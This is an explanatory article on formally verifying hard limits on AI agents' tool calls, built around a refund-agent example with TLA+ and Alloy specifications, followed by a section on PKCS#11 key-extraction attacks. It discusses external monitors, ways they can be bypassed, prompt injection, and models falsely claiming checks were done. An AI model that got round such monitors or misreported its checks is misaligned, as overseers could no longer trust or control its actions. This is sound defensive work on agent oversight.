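# Formal verification of hard limits on the actions of tool-using AI agents

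## What is a non-negotiable constraint on an agent's actions, and what would it mean to prove one?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise description of what it may and may not do. Chip makers, cryptographers and the builders of operating-system kernels have used it for decades, mostly where a single overlooked case can let an attacker in. More recently, researchers and cloud companies have begun to apply the same methods to AI agents, which are language models with access to software tools that pay out money, send messages or change records. They aim to pick out a few rules on the agent's tool use, called action constraints, that must hold in every run, whatever the agent's goal or instructions, and to prove that no run can break them. This is a narrower aim than proving that an agent is "safe".

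### The agent loop and a refund agent

Marc Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells software for controlling agents. In each pass through the loop, the model reads its context, which contains its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. It then writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record step i as c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i), where n_i is the tool's name, a_i its arguments, r_i the result and i the position in the sequence.

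The model only produces text, and money moves when the surrounding software acts on that text. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* bases its argument on this separation, which allows other software to refuse a request before it is carried out.

For example, a customer-service agent for an online shop might have four tools. verify_identity checks who the customer is, request_approval asks a human colleague to approve a refund, issue_refund pays money back, and send_email sends a message. The shop wants four constraints to hold in every run.

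- C1: No refund goes out before the agent has verified the customer's identity.
- C2: Any single refund above $500 needs a human's approval of that order and that exact amount.
- C3: Refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid for it.
- C4: Payment data never reaches an outside address.

Such constraints are ordinary. Brooker's example of a rule worth enforcing caps a refund at the purchase price and allows only one refund per order. AWS's product documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with a $500 limit.

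### A rule in the prompt and a rule outside the model

The obvious way to impose C1 to C4 is to write them into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) treats this as the normal arrangement for customer-service agents. It often works, but the rule is then only one of many pieces of text that influence the model's next output. A customer's message may contain words crafted to pass for an instruction (a prompt injection), or the model may write as if a verification had taken place when none had. In a long run, the rule can also disappear from the context, because software that compresses the context to save room tends to keep what the task needs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that such compression gives no priority to a constraint that never comes up until somebody breaks it.

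The alternative is a monitor, a component outside the model that allows, blocks or changes each tool call before it runs. If the agent requests a $620 refund and there is no matching approval on record, the monitor blocks the refund, regardless of what led to the request. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Shawn Bice of AWS compares this to chess, where the game itself, rather than a prompt, determines which moves exist.

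Brooker grants that careful prompting greatly improves an agent's success rate, but he denies that it is sufficient for safety, because the flexibility people want from agents also makes it hard to say in advance what they will do. A shop could also put the checks inside the code of each tool. AWS accepts that this is more robust than a prompt and objects mainly to the upkeep, since security logic scattered over many tools is hard to audit. That objection seems weak for a shop with four tools. C3 could easily be checked inside issue_refund. C1 is a better case for a separate monitor, because issue_refund would need access to what a different tool had returned.

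### How small error rates add up

If a model follows a rule at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that it completes N steps without a violation is p^N. An agent that complies 99.9% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368). Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, used the same numbers in December 2026 to launch AWS Greenlight, a service that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules. ITWeb quotes him as putting the result at "about a 35%", which is slightly low. At p = 0.99, the chance drops below one half after only 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation, the agent would need an error rate of roughly one in 100,000 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*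 (2025) shows that, at a constant failure rate, each extra "nine" of required reliability divides the length of task an agent can manage by ten.

Real errors are not independent, and the evidence is mixed on whether agents do better or worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula on 23,392 episodes with ten models. For one of them, Qwen3 30B, the formula predicted 33.0% success on long tasks, but the model achieved 22.2%. Yet average success across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the formula predicts when applied to the average (to about 34%). *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and that no model was perfectly reliable per step on any non-trivial task. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that independent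 compounding is a useful null model but not a confirmed law, which seems about right. These studies measure whether agents get tasks right, which is not the same as whether they obey a rule.

For a hard limit, though, it matters less whether errors are independent, because the expected number of violations is the same either way. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number in 1,000 steps is one. Those steps can be spread across many runs. A refund agent that makes five calls per customer reaches 1,000 calls after 200 customers. Bice calculates that an airline making 100,000 booking changes a day with a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers.

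Measured compliance is well short of 99.9%. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, ran four models on 207 tool-use tasks and counted a run as conforming if it broke none of the formal rules. The methods they compared against reached at most 93%. Their own system reached 100%, as one should expect when its monitor blocks the calls that the score counts as violations, so the 93% is more informative. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, had GPT 5.4 play a customer-service agent in simulated airline, retail and telecom settings. The model averaged 0.42 on a measure that requires success in all four attempts at a task. They found that compliance fails when the agent does something forbidden, such as granting an ineligible change, or leaves out a required step, such as identification.

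### The basic terms

A trace is the sequence of tool calls, results and states in one run. The state is the information the software stores between calls. In this example, it includes whether the customer has passed verification, which approvals exist, and how much each order cost and how much has been refunded. In a compliant run on a $620 order, verify_identity returns true, request_approval returns approval for a $620 refund on that order, issue_refund pays the $620, and send_email notifies the customer.

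A specification describes mathematically which traces are acceptable. C1 becomes the requirement that every call to issue_refund must come after a call to verify_identity, for the same customer, that returned true. He et al. formalise airline rules in the same way. One such rule is that a reservation can be cancelled only after a check on it has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown. An abstract specification keeps only the states and actions on which the constraints depend. For C1 to C3, it keeps a handful of facts about each customer and order and omits the entire conversation.

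An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. C3 is an invariant requiring that refunded(o) ≤ paid(o) for every order o. The proof starts before any refund, when refunded(o) is zero and the condition holds. Only issue_refund changes refunded(o). If the software runs it for an amount a only when refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o), the new total is still at most paid(o). The other three tools change neither number. So if the software handles calls one at a time, the condition holds after any number of calls. Unlike p^N, this guarantee does not weaken as N grows, which is the advantage of proof over even a very good success rate.

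Arguments of this shape work for safety properties. The standard definition comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who model a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops simply repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property means that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a point of no return:

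σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ_i β ∉ P

where σ_i is the first i states of σ. C1 fits. Once a refund has gone to an unverified customer, verifying her afterwards does not repair the trace. C2 and C3 fit for the same reason. C4 fits too, but only if the state also records which pieces of text derive from payment data, since otherwise nothing visible in the trace marks the moment of the leak.

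A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is an example, because however long a customer has waited, the money might still come. This is why Elkoussy and Perez's software, which checks each partial trace before the next call runs, has to put off any "must eventually" rule until the run is over. Adding a deadline turns such a rule into a safety property, since a breach of "within 14 days" is plain on day 15. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The shop needs both kinds of property, because an agent that never does anything satisfies C1 to C4.

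Most of these proofs use three techniques. Model checking explores every reachable state of a model to look for a violation. In a toy shop with two orders and refunds of $300, $510 or $600, a model checker tries every sequence in which the tools can run. If the designer had let request_approval record a "yes" without the amount, the checker would return a counterexample, a specific sequence of steps in which a human approves $510 and the agent pays out $600.

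An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data. For C2, the formula describes a call that the written rules allow for an amount above $500 without approval of that amount. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the rules enforce C2 for every amount, including amounts that nobody tested.

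In theorem proving, a person or a program writes a proof and software checks each step. This usually takes the most labour, but the result can cover any number of orders and customers, whereas the model checker covered only the toy shop. The argument for C3 above is a small example of this approach.

### Four things a proof may be about

A company that announces a proof that its agent never over-refunds could mean four quite different things.

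Proving a constraint could mean proving something about the rule set, the written constraints that a monitor applies, which vendors often call a policy. Such a proof concerns the text of the rules and doesn't require a running agent. AWS gives an example in Cedar, its open-source language for authorisation rules. One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold-tier customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. In Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the first rule never has any effect. AWS's analysis software turns both rules into formulas and detects the conflict before anyone deploys them.

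Proving a constraint could mean proving that the agent's design satisfies it. The design is a model of the tools, the rules and the intended order of work, and the proof shows that no reachable trace of this model breaks the constraint. He and colleagues have the agent write a plan, which a verifier checks before any tool runs. In their worked example, the verifier rejects a cancellation plan that doesn't check whether any flights have already been flown. They also add a monitor, because the language model that carries out the plan may depart from it.

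A proof about the monitor has to show that it applies the rule set correctly and that every call passes through it. Brooker's design relies on network controls to force all of the agent's outgoing data through the gateway where the monitor sits. If the refund agent could reach the payment system by another route, proving that the monitor applies the rules correctly would not guarantee anything about refunds.

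The last target for proof is the learned policy, which is how the trained model chooses its next action. A proof here would show that the model never even proposes a refund for an unverified customer, on any input. Such proofs are far harder to obtain for a large language model, but C1 does not need one as long as the monitor works correctly.

A claim of proof may concern the rule set, the monitor that enforces it, or the learned policy that proposes actions. According to ITWeb, Garman told his audience that mathematical logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service that analyses rules for conflicts and then blocks offending calls from outside the agent. Read charitably, Garman's claim is about the rule set and the monitor, since the learned policy can still propose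 forbidden refunds. Bice was more careful, saying in the Computertrends account that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that an organisation has specified and modelled. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies found by May 2026 and concluded that no system yet gave formally grounded guarantees for an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks. *Soteria*, which came out after that search, provides a verified plan backed by a monitor, but not a proof about the model.

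### Why only a few rules qualify

Most of what a shop wants from its agent is a poor candidate for proof. A rule must first be precise. AWS's documentation describes its example limit as "$500 or less" but writes the formal condition as amount < 500, so a refund of exactly $500 satisfies the sentence and fails the rule. The difference in money is trivial, but it shows that a solver or monitor checks only the formal condition, not what whoever wrote the rule meant. Bice's example for an airline, never to leave a passenger stranded, is even less precise, and it can't be proved until the airline decides what counts as stranded, including whether a six-hour wait does.

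The rule also has to depend on facts that the monitor can observe. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark of cases in which the facts that decide compliance never appear in the agent's visible context, so an action can look proper and still break the rules. "No refunds to customers under investigation for fraud" would create such cases if only the fraud team's database listed those customers. The source of a fact also matters. AWS contrasts a customer's tier, which the monitor reads from a login token that the model cannot alter, with an order quantity, which the model supplies. Similarly, C1 has to rest on the recorded result of verify_identity, not on the model's statement that it has checked. A rule about free text, such as "never promise a refund by email", needs a labeller, a component that turns text into facts for the monitor. The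 labeller is often a language model itself, which reintroduces an error rate.

The rule must also be important enough to justify stopping work. He and colleagues warn that a blocked call can leave an agent halfway through a task with no good way to undo the steps it has already taken. C1 to C4 justify that risk because refunded money and leaked card numbers are hard to recover. "Offer a voucher before a refund" doesn't justify it and can stay in the prompt, because an occasional lapse costs the shop very little.

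## How can a constraint be specified without describing the implementation?

An abstract specification of C1 to C3 can leave out the prompt, the model's weights, the shop's database and its network code, because none of the three constraints mentions them. Leslie Lamport, who designed the widely used specification language TLA+, compares a specification to a map in his chapter *TLA+* (2006). Someone driving from Amarillo to Houston wants a different map of Texas from someone prospecting for helium. The chapter's example, an invoicing system with four operations, is similar to the refund agent. Apart from inputs and outputs, its specification needs only two variables, the stock of each product and the state of each order.

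He advises first writing out a single correct run informally, because that settles what counts as one step. The compliant run on the $620 order has four steps, one for each tool call.

### Three variables and four tools

The specification of the refund agent needs three variables:

- verified, the set of customers who have passed the identity check
- approved, the set of pairs (o, a) such that a human has approved a refund of amount a on order o
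- refunded(o), the total refunded so far on order o

It also needs two facts that never change: owner(o), the customer who placed order o, and paid(o), the amount she paid for it. At the start, both sets are empty and every total is zero. Each tool has an effect on the variables and a guard, a condition that must hold for the call to go ahead.

| Tool call | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| verify_identity(c) | none | if the check succeeds, c joins verified |
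| request_approval(o, a) | none | if the human agrees, (o, a) joins approved |
| issue_refund(o, a) | owner(o) is in verified; and a ≤ 500 or (o, a) is in approved; and refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o) | refunded(o) grows by a |
| send_email(text) | none | none of the three variables changes |

A call whose guard is false changes nothing. The amount a must be positive, since a "refund" of −$100 would lower the recorded total and allow another payout. The identity service and the human approver are outside the agent, so the specification allows either a yes or a no from each at any time.

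A guard and an effect together make up a tool contract. The contracts that He and colleagues use are slightly different. Each has a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs, while a separate formula over the whole trace covers anything about earlier calls. In the table, the guard of issue_refund can refer to earlier calls because the variables record them. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that modify orders and issue refunds, takes an approach closer to the table's. It treats each proposed call as a request to move from one state to another, because whether the call should be allowed may depend on stored records, earlier actions or a previous authorisation.

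### An agent that may propose anything

The table doesn't describe how the agent decides what to do. The specification assumes that the agent may propose any call with any arguments at every step. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, by writing the AI as a procedure with no body. The only information available to the verifier is the type of value the procedure returns, so it has to prove the property for every value of that type. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, suggests doing the equivalent in model checking by treating the language model's outputs as arbitrary choices.

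*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) assumes instead that the model is a superhuman adversary that cannot bypass the monitor or rewrite its rules. Assuming a more capable model doesn't change what has to be proved, because the proof already covers every possible sequence of calls, including those a brilliant attacker would choose and those a confused model would make by mistake.

The chooser is an over-approximation, meaning that it can do everything the real agent can do and more. Let A be the set of traces that the real agent can produce through the guarded tools, and B the set that the chooser can produce through them. Then A ⊆ B. If every trace in B satisfies C1, so does every trace in A, and nobody has had to study the model to find this out. (Whether the argument survives contact with a real learned policy is a later question.)

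It doesn't help with liveness. A chooser that may do anything may send emails forever, so B contains traces in which a customer who is owed a refund never gets one, no matter how well the real agent behaves.

The other drawback is false alarms. B is usually much larger than A, so a model checker may return a counterexample that the real system could never produce. Suppose the shop wants to check that a fraudster with a stolen order number never gets a refund. The specification allows the identity service to approve anybody, so the checker reports a run in which the service approves the fraudster. The designer can remove this alarm by describing the identity service in more detail, or by stating the assumption that it makes no mistakes. It is worse to remove an alarm by assuming that the agent behaves well, for example that it always looks up an order before refunding it, because the proof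 then depends on the model's behaviour again.

### The same specification in TLA+ and Alloy

In TLA+, the core of the refund agent takes about a dozen lines:

```
Init == /\ verified = {}
        /\ approved = {}
        /\ refunded = [o \in Orders |-> 0]

Refund(o, a) ==
        /\ owner[o] \in verified
        /\ (a <= 500 \/ <<o, a>> \in approved)
        /\ refunded[o] + a <= paid[o]
        /\ refunded' = [refunded EXCEPT ![o] = refunded[o] + a]
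        /\ UNCHANGED <<verified, approved>>

Next == \/ \E c \in Customers : Verify(c)
        \/ \E o \in Orders, a \in Amounts : Approve(o, a) \/ Refund(o, a)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<verified, approved, refunded>>
```

/\ and \/ mean "and" and "or". Init describes the first state. Next is the next-state relation, which defines the steps allowed. In it, a plain variable stands for its value before the step, and a primed one, such as refunded', for its value after. Verify(c) adds c to verified, and Approve(o, a) adds the pair to approved. \E means "there exists", so the unconstrained chooser can pick any customer, order or amount. The last line requires a run to start in a state that satisfies Init, and every step either to satisfy Next or to leave all three variables unchanged. C3 is then the claim that refunded[o] <= paid[o] is an invariant of Spec.

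Lamport calls a step that changes nothing a stuttering step. Failed identity checks, refused refunds and all emails are stuttering steps here, so the TLA+ text doesn't need to mention them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar idea. Its system proves that each tool call it generates keeps a compliant trace compliant. If it can't find such a call after a set number of attempts, it emits an error call that does nothing. No rule mentions that call, so the trace stays compliant.

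Specifications like this stay short. Almost every TLA+ specification that Lamport knew of in 2006 was at most about 2,000 lines long, because engineers who write longer ones can't understand them and start again at a higher level. A short specification can still have many states. Lamport's invoicing system, cut down to two orders, two products and small quantities, had about 70,000 reachable states, which a model checker explored in under 30 seconds on his laptop. *SoK* lists the rapid growth in the number of states on long tasks among the obstacles to checking agents this way.

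Alloy, which Daniel Jackson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, describes a system through sets of objects and the relations between them. A designer can make each call an object, with relations that give its order, its amount and the calls that came earlier. C2 then reads:

```
all r: Refund | r.amount > 500 implies
  some p: Approval | p in r.earlier and p.order = r.order and p.amount = r.amount
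```

Here "all" means "for every" and "some" means "there is at least one". Alloy's analyser turns the description into a true-or-false formula and looks for a counterexample among all cases up to a size the user sets.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses Alloy to model an agent that arranges events and emails the participants. The model labels each message by confidentiality and defines a hazard as a condition on the state, such as private data having reached an unauthorised tool (the same kind of rule as C4). With the rules in force, Alloy found no hazardous trace but did find safe ones, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. The safe traces show that the rules still let the agent act, which matters because a specification whose guards are never true satisfies every safety property. Both results cover only traces up to the size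 Alloy searched.

### Constraints as formulas

The table and the TLA+ text describe how the system may move. The constraints themselves are often easier to read as statements about a trace, written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Dantas and colleagues found temporal logic behind 13 of the 38 studies in their review, more than any other formalism. C1 to C3 need two operators. □φ means that φ holds at every position in the trace. once(φ) means that φ holds now or held at some earlier position. It looks only into the past, so a monitor can evaluate it at the moment of the call. For every order o and amount a:

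- C1: □( issue_refund(o, a) → once(verify_ok(owner(o))) )
- C2: □( issue_refund(o, a) ∧ a > 500 → once(approve_ok(o, a)) )
- C3: □( refunded(o) ≤ paid(o) )

Here issue_refund(o, a) means that the refund runs, not just that the agent proposes it. C1 requires that the order's owner has passed the identity check before any refund on that order runs. C2 has the same form, but requires that a human has approved that amount for that order. In C3, □ means that the invariant holds at every moment.

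In the airline rules of He and colleagues, the reservation number in a cancellation must match the one in the earlier lookup. C1 likewise ties each refund to the owner of that order. Without this match, verifying one customer would allow refunds on every order in the shop.

The set verified contains exactly the customers for whom once(verify_ok(c)) is true, so the guard "owner(o) is in verified" is equivalent to C1, but a program can check it without rereading the trace. C3 needs a variable because it adds up amounts, and these temporal operators can't do arithmetic.

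Most rules that a shop might want follow one of a few patterns, and each pattern determines what the state has to remember.

| Pattern | Formula | Example | What the state remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | □ ¬b | The agent never refunds a gift card | nothing |
| Only after | □( b → once(a) ) | C1 | whether a has happened |
| At most n times | □( count(b) ≤ n ) | One refund per order | a counter; C3 uses a running total instead |
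| Only with a matching approval | □( b(x) → once(approve(x)) ) | C2 | the details of each approval |
| Never by the same party | □( approve(x, p) → ¬once(request(x, p)) ) | Nobody approves a refund that she asked for | who asked for what |

Patterns save effort but leave some choices open. C2 requires a matching approval but doesn't specify whether one approval can cover two identical refunds. Under the specification above, it can, because nothing removes a pair from approved. If the shop wants single-use approvals, the effect of issue_refund has to delete the pair. The current variables also don't record who requested and who approved each refund, so the shop would have to add that information to apply the last pattern to its human staff.

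### Refinement

A proof about three variables is useful to the shop only if it applies to the software that pays out money. Refinement connects the two by requiring every behaviour of the detailed system to be a behaviour of the abstract specification once the extra detail is ignored. The standard illustration, in Lamport's *Advanced Topics*, is that a clock showing hours, minutes and seconds should count as an implementation of a clock showing only hours and minutes. Lamport explains in *Stuttering Steps* that specifications must therefore allow steps that change nothing, because a specification that required the minute display to change at every step would rule out clocks with a seconds display.

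The shop's real refund code takes many steps that the specification leaves out. It reads the order, contacts the payment provider, waits, perhaps retries, and writes to a log. To relate the code to the specification, the designer defines refunded(o) as the sum of all completed payouts for order o in the shop's ledger. Only the step that records a completed payout changes this sum, so the others are stuttering steps.

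More exactly, refinement requires a relation R between abstract and concrete states such that:

1. The two initial states are related by R.
2. Whenever an abstract state s and a concrete state t are related, and the software moves from t to t′ on some proposed call, the specification allows a step on the same call from s to some s′ that is related to t′.

Moon and Varshney also match the visible effects of the two steps, and they require the concrete step to obey the concrete rule whenever the abstract step obeys the abstract rule.

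A safety property proved of the specification then carries over to the real software by induction. Any run of the software, whatever calls the agent proposes, starts in a state related to the abstract initial state, by condition 1. By condition 2, the specification can match each step in turn, which builds an abstract run with the same proposed calls. The unconstrained chooser could have proposed those calls, so the proof covers this abstract run, and refunded(o) never exceeds paid(o) in it. The ledger's total equals refunded(o), so it never exceeds paid(o) either. In TLA+ the argument is shorter, because one specification implements another when the first logically implies the second. If Impl ⇒ Spec and Spec ⇒ □Inv, then Impl ⇒ □Inv.

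Moon and Varshney checked a version of this proof by machine and applied it to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on a list, and take only a bounded number of steps. The result assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified code. They modelled PocketFlow's interface with only four kinds of action, so their work demonstrates the method more than it tests whether the method scales.

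Few teams have historically gone this far. Lamport wrote in 2006 that proving real code against a specification was practical only for small, extremely critical applications, and that most engineers only checked a few properties of the high-level design. Language models are reducing the work. Moon and Varshney had them write the specifications and proofs, which Dafny checked in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, had coding agents write TLA+ models of 48 open-source systems. They compared the models with recorded runs of the real code and found 249 bugs. This is good evidence that automatically written models can be faithful enough to be useful, but it doesn't prove refinement, because recorded runs are only a sample of what the code can do.

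### What an abstraction can hide

A designer can safely leave a restriction out of a specification. The specification then allows more than can really happen, and the worst result is a false alarm. But if she leaves out something that can really happen, verification may miss a violation.

Lamport's specification of an invoicing system treats placing an order as a single event, so it can't describe one user placing an order before the system has replied to another. He says that whether this matters depends on what the specification is for. It matters a good deal for the refund agent, because the table treats checking the guard and paying the money as one step. Suppose two requests for $400 each arrive together on the $620 order, and the real code reads the total for both before paying either. The code reads a total of zero each time and approves both requests, so the shop pays out $800.

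A refinement proof would expose this mistake. When the second payout reaches the ledger, the specification has no matching step, because 400 + 400 > 620, and condition 2 fails. But most teams never attempt the proof, and a model checker run only on the abstract specification will report that C3 holds.

Refinement does not catch every omission. Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool, issue_credit, which compensates customers in store credit, and nobody adds credit to the definition of refunded(o). Every credit then looks like a stuttering step. The proof succeeds and C3 is true as written, but a customer can collect $620 in cash and another $620 in credit. Moon and Varshney found a similar problem in their experiments. When their specification template had no field for something an agent could do, a language model that had seen the code left the nearest field unused. The safety condition on that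 field was then trivially true, and the specification passed both the proof and all three of their quality checks.

Cheng and colleagues sensibly choose variables by starting from the invariants and modelling whatever can affect them. For a hash map (a data structure that stores entries in slots), they modelled the contents of each slot, because one invariant was that no entry may be lost, but left out the hash function, because no invariant depended on it. Modelling everything is impractical because the number of states grows combinatorially with the number of variables. But the rule works only if the designer knows every way in which a quantity can change. For C3, she would do better to start from a list of every tool that can move value to a customer, not just the one with "refund" in its name. Later stages won't correct an omission made here. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from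 Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) acknowledges that its own system would still enforce a badly specified invariant.

### The case for partial specifications

Jackson and Wing argued in *Lightweight formal methods* (1996) against trying to make specifications complete. In their experience, a proof usually cost about ten times as much as the specification, and projects often could not afford even the specification. They recommended a less expressive language that a tool can analyse automatically, a model of only the parts of the system that carry real risk, and an analysis that looks for errors instead of proofs. They wrote that nobody should start a specification before knowing which risks it is meant to reduce and where it will fall short. Jackson later expanded on the approach in *Software Abstractions* (2006), a book built around Alloy.

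A search that finds no error doesn't prove that there is none, so the common objection is that this approach reduces formal methods to testing. Jackson and Wing reply that the real weakness of testing is that it so often misses bugs. A tool that checks every case in an enormous space finds far more of them than tests that sample a tiny fraction. Alloy's designers add the "small scope hypothesis", that most bugs show up in some small case.

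This seems right for ordinary software, which Jackson and Wing had in mind, though they made an exception for safety-critical work. It is less reassuring for a hard limit on an agent. If each partial refund let through a one-cent rounding error, and the ledger only came out wrong after eleven of them, a search limited to ten steps would miss the problem. For a specification as small as the refund agent's, however, the shop can first run the bounded search, which takes little compute and returns concrete counterexamples, and then rely on the inductive proof of C3, which covers any number of steps.

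Working with incomplete descriptions also has some support from practice. *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997) reports that lightweight methods showed significant promise at a NASA facility that checks other teams' software, where analysts have to work fast on unfinished specifications and can't choose the notation.

A harder problem, which Jackson and Wing admit was poorly understood, is how to combine several partial specifications of one system. The shop might have one for refunds and another for emails, written by different people. Suppose the first forbids any refund until the customer has received a confirmation email, and the second forbids sending that email until the refund has been paid. Each makes sense alone, and a monitor can enforce both, but the agent could then never issue a refund.

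## How are secure interfaces verified at the design stage?

Rules and commands that make sense individually can combine to let an attacker in. Computer security researchers have known this since the early 1990s. According to *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021), the first published case concerned a device in the cash-machine network.

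Verifying a secure interface has the same structure as verifying the refund agent. The interface offers a small set of commands, a hostile caller may issue them in any order, and a few properties must hold regardless. In *Formal Methods for Security*, Basin (2021) says that a proof about such a system needs precise descriptions of the system, the adversary and the properties. One of his examples, that withdrawing funds requires first entering a PIN, has the same form as C1.

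### Two reasonable commands and a stolen key

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request, so a bank never has to keep them on an ordinary server. Smartcards and USB tokens do the same on a smaller scale. The most popular interface to these devices is PKCS#11, a standard first proposed in 1995. An application refers to a key by a handle, a name that reveals nothing about the key's value. Each key has attributes that determine which commands may use it, and a key marked "sensitive" must never leave the device unencrypted.

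Devices need to back up and exchange keys, so the wrap command encrypts one key under another and returns the result. The decrypt command decrypts data that the caller supplies. *On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) showed how an attacker can combine the two commands. The attacker needs handles for an exportable sensitive key, k, and for a second key, w, that has both the wrap and decrypt attributes.

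1. He asks the device to wrap k under w, and it returns the ciphertext E_w(k).
2. He asks the device to decrypt that ciphertext with w, and it returns k.

Each command works as described, but a wrapped key is only a string of bytes, so the device cannot detect that the data it decrypts in step 2 is a key.

A shop could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose verify_identity sends a code to the customer's email address on file, and the shop adds a tool, change_address, for customers who switch email accounts. A fraudster asks the agent to change the address, receives the code, passes the check and gets a refund. C1 still holds as written, because a successful check came before the refund. The specification in the previous section can't show what went wrong because it has no variable for email addresses.

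PKCS#11's designers had claimed that a sensitive key "will always remain sensitive". Clulow read this claim narrowly, as covering keys that are also marked unextractable, which the wrap command refuses to export. Wrap-then-decrypt doesn't touch those, but other attacks of his do. One uses a command that derives a new key by combining an old one with a known value Δ. Triple DES, a cipher common at the time, applies three keys (a, b, c) in turn. If the attacker encrypts a message P under (a, b, c) and decrypts the result under (a⊕Δ, b, c), where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, the operations with b and c cancel:

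P′ = D_{a⊕Δ}( E_a(P) )

He can now search for a alone, which takes about 2^56 trials, not much more than breaking the older single DES.

Manufacturers could fix some of these flaws, for instance by forbidding the use of the same key for both wrapping and decrypting. But a wrapped key carries no record of its attributes, so an attacker can import it twice, once as a wrapping key and once as a decrypting key. Clulow concluded that only a change to the standard's key format would stop this.

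### Searching every order of commands

Delaune, Kremer and Steel (2008), in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, reduced the key-management core of a 392-page standard to about a page of rules. Their rule for wrapping one symmetric key with another is

h(x₁, y₁), h(x₂, y₂); wrap(x₁), extract(x₂) → senc(y₂, y₁)

Here h(x, y) means that x is a handle for the key y. If the attacker knows a handle for y₁ with the wrap attribute and a handle for y₂ with the extract attribute, he can learn y₂ encrypted under y₁. The left side of the rule is a guard and the right side is an effect, as in the refund agent's table. The state consists of everything the attacker knows and the current attributes of every key. He can send any command at any time, with any arguments he knows, and the only property to check is that he never learns a sensitive key.

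They ran a model checker on this model. Whenever it found an attack, they restricted the interface and ran the checker again. Each row below keeps the restrictions of the rows above it.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the standard's own restrictions | Clulow's wrap-then-decrypt attack |
| No key may have both wrap and decrypt | New attack: the attacker encrypts his own key under a device key, imports it with unwrap and wraps the sensitive key under it |
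| No key may have both encrypt and unwrap | Attack: he wraps a key under itself and imports it again, which gives him a second handle that can decrypt |
| No key may have both wrap and unwrap | No attack found |
| Public-key pairs added | Attack: he encrypts his own key with the device's public key and imports it |
| Some keys may leave only under a key that an administrator has marked as trusted | Attack: he steals the trusted key first |
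| The trusted key may itself leave only under a trusted key | No attack found |

Seven of the ten experiments produced an attack, most of them within seconds. The repairs in the table are the ones a competent engineer would think of, but several of them only led to a different attack. Even the rule against setting both wrap and decrypt on one key fails if the device checks only the current attributes, because an attacker can set wrap, export the sensitive key, unset wrap and then set decrypt. The device has to make both attributes permanent once set, which amounts to keeping a record of the key's history.

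Earlier analyses allowed only one handle per key, so they could not find the attack that uses a second handle. They also treated attributes as facts that stay true for ever, which can produce false attacks in which the intruder takes two mutually exclusive steps from the same state.

A search like this needs a finite number of states, but an attacker can nest encryptions without limit. Delaune and colleagues proved that, under their rules, if any attack exists, there is one in which every term has the expected type, such as a key where a key belongs. Such terms have a bounded size. The problem remains undecidable if the device can create unlimited new keys, so they also fixed the number of keys and handles. If the checker finds no attack, that result therefore holds only up to that number, and only for the commands in the model. They left out the command that derives new keys, so the checker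 could not have found the triple DES attack.

### Testing real devices

Those attacks worked against a model of the standard. Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues note in *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!* that somebody still had to try each one by hand on a device. In *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues automated this with a program called Tookan. Tookan sends commands to a device to find out which functions the device supports, builds a model from the answers and passes it to a model checker. If the checker finds an attack, Tookan carries it out on the device.

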